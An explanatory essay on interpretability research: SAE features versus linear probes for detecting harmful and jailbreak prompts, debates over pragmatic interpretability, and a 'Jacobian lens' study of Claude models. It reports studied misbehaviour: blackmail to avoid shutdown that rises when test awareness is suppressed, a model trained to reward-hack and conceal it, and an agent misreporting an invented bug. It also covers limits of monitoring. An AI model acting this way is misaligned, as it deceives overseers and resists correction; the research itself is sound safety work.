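In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect a known danger, harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. These included requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They compared the features with a linear probe on the model's activations. They trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

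The score was the chance that a method ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single feature could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap with the probe.

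The researchers had expected features to have an advantage on new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. One reason this advantage did not appear was that the SAE lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so a check on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss. On new prompts, the drop raised the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

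Smith and colleagues also considered other explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones.

The features were more useful for finding problems in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The group then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, making the comparison slightly unfair to the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find similar flaws. It also reports that SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

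Results on other tasks were mixed. Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE features had a slight advantage, and an Apollo Research study in which linear probes were better at detecting deception. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the growing number of negative results as a reason to doubt that SAEs recover meaningful features. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* expresses more hope for future versions, but distinguishes that hope from a belief that current SAEs work well.

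Researchers can train a probe only for something they have already defined and collected examples of. These results are therefore strong evidence against using SAE features to detect a known problem when a probe is available, but weaker evidence against using features to discover a problem nobody has thought of, as with the question marks.

High label scores do not replace practical tests. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme dictionary in which a few unreadable features do all the reconstruction and the rest respond to particular pairs of words. With 2,000 unreadable features and 98,000 word-pair features, 98% of the dictionary would be easy to label, but the labels would explain almost none of the model's activity. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

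### Aiming for a full account or a useful one

After these and similar results, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader change in the team's aims, from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

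Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". Nanda is quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* as saying that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want. If he is right, researchers cannot realistically prove that a mechanism is absent from a model, but they can still establish that particular mechanisms are present and make limited predictions.

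Other researchers still want a much fuller account. Olah and colleagues hope to separate real weights from interference so that they can analyse a whole model. Cammarata thinks neurons are already clean enough to make such an analysis more realistic. A reader replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs, just as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is a good reason to fund research without an immediate use, but it is not evidence that a complete account of a language model is possible.

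*The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the practice of judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen measure "quietly broken". The DeepMind test illustrates a possible problem. The linear probe won easily, but its success reveals little about how the model recognises a harmful request or what it then does with that information. A team that judged tools only by detection would have little reason to find out. But the test also exposed a weakness in SAEs that reconstruction scores and readable labels had not shown.

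A more basic objection is that a model may not consist of features with separate meanings. There is good evidence that many concepts have their own directions in activation space, but this doesn't show that everything the model computes has one, or that a person could understand each direction without knowing how the model uses it. For instance, a computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a simple job, but it may not match anything in the program's input or output, so examples of either would not explain it.

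Some of a model's knowledge may not correspond to any direction in its activations. A chess program could always move its knights correctly by following many small rules, without any component that represents how a knight moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a model had a harmful tendency that was tacit in this sense, even a perfect dictionary of its activations would have no feature for it.

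This objection is strongest against the hope of checking a list of features one by one, and weaker against studying what features do, the method Sun and colleagues used to explain several dense features.

### Holism and the meaning of a part

Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words in the language, a view called holism about meaning. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words as points in a space, with similar words close together. Two models can use entirely different spaces and still represent the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both.

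SAE features suggest that a model might instead build the meaning of "king" out of features such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader", rather than relying on the word's similarity to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues against this interpretation. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many strips would be identical, and a person could use them to rebuild many words, but no strip would be a part of a word's meaning. Likewise, features can rebuild an activation without being parts of its meaning.

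Grindrod also looked at which features were active when a small model read the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four were noticeably active. One fired on forms of "grow", another fired on words ending in "-ing", and the other two concerned the first person and verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature already had most of the word's meaning, so the SAE had not broken that meaning into simpler parts. Larger dictionaries can make this problem worse. A small dictionary might have separate features for red, blue, green, circle and square, while a larger one has six features for combinations such as "red circle".

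Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units alongside words, and that both can belong to the same network of relations. This requires features to be countable, but there is always another direction between any two directions. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how many features there are. Because features split as dictionaries grow, the number depends partly on researchers' choices.

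Grindrod's argument is about what words mean, but something similar applies to a feature's effects on a model's behavior. The two "green" features in Anthropic's experiment had similar labels but different roles because they fed into different later features. A feature's role more plausibly depends on a limited set of other features, which can change from prompt to prompt, than on all of them. If it depended on all of them, researchers could not explain any one feature without explaining all the others. The evidence does not support such a strong form of holism. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the effects of single features were enough to rank combinations of 16 features very accurately.

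### Representations a model can put into words

Some representations seem to keep the same meaning across many uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues searched for them in Anthropic's Claude models by looking for concepts that a model could name if asked. The accompanying summary, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that such information enters a shared space that many brain processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

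The researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)], with t′ at or after t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the matrix that produces token scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The group calls this method the Jacobian lens. Averaging matters because an activation can promote a word on one prompt for reasons that do not apply to others.

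The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations made from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

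To check whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction of each intermediate concept by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

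The same direction can also serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101, just over half, at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. These directions seem to have a meaning that is partly independent of the question.

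Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced performance on multi-step questions to nearly zero but had little effect on tasks such as judging sentiment.

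Only a small fraction of SAE features align with the J-space. The others mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping, so the lens could help researchers decide which features to examine first.

### Using the lens to audit models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a scenario in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. After this change, the model said it was in a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0.

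This result shows how testing a model's behaviour differs from knowing the mechanism behind it. Zero attempts in 180 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. More runs would have lowered that limit, but would not have revealed that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

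Nanda suggests a simpler explanation for part of the blackmail result in one of the invited responses Anthropic published in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Removing these directions may mainly stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes influences what it does next. He still expects some real effect.

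The lens also found signs of a hidden objective. Researchers had trained a model to raise its scores by exploiting biases in the systems that graded its answers, and to conceal this from users. At the start of the model's responses, even to a simple multiplication problem, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when an older, simpler lens was applied to the model that had it.

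Nanda, whose team reproduced the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and he expects many false alarms. He notes that in the paper's tests with an automated auditor, the lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings but much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The case for using SAEs is therefore stronger in auditing than in DeepMind's detection task, but they are only one of several imperfect auditing tools.

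Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict that, if a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers when someone interrupted a task with a question. They tested it, without interruptions, on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed less of the improvement, so the account explained only part of what the training had changed.

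### Whether a small set could be enough

A small set of reportable concepts would make a model much easier to study. With 25 directions active at one token, there are 300 possible pairs, compared with more than 27,000 for the active features in the largest Haiku transcoder. If researchers only want to know which concepts a model used to reach a particular conclusion, they may often not need a complete dictionary.

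They could rule out harmful plans in this way only if such plans always required the workspace and the lens could read everything in it. The lens can't yet read everything, because it only has directions for single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions for a model in the text it reads, appears as two separate words. In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a true workspace might distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on. The lens would show "dog" in both cases.

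Because of this limitation, the problem of interactions recurs on a smaller scale. If the lens showed "user", "assistant" and "deceive", a researcher would not know whether the model was planning to deceive the user or had noticed that the user was trying to deceive it. The list of active concepts would be the same in both cases, even though they call for opposite responses.

A harmful plan might also bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use it, and they don't know how information enters it. When a model writes lines of a fixed width, it keeps track of their length without using the J-space, but the length appears there if someone asks for it. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might run just as automatically, and the researchers decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Researchers could test this by training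 a harmful habit into a model for longer and longer, and checking whether the lens stops detecting it while the behaviour continues.
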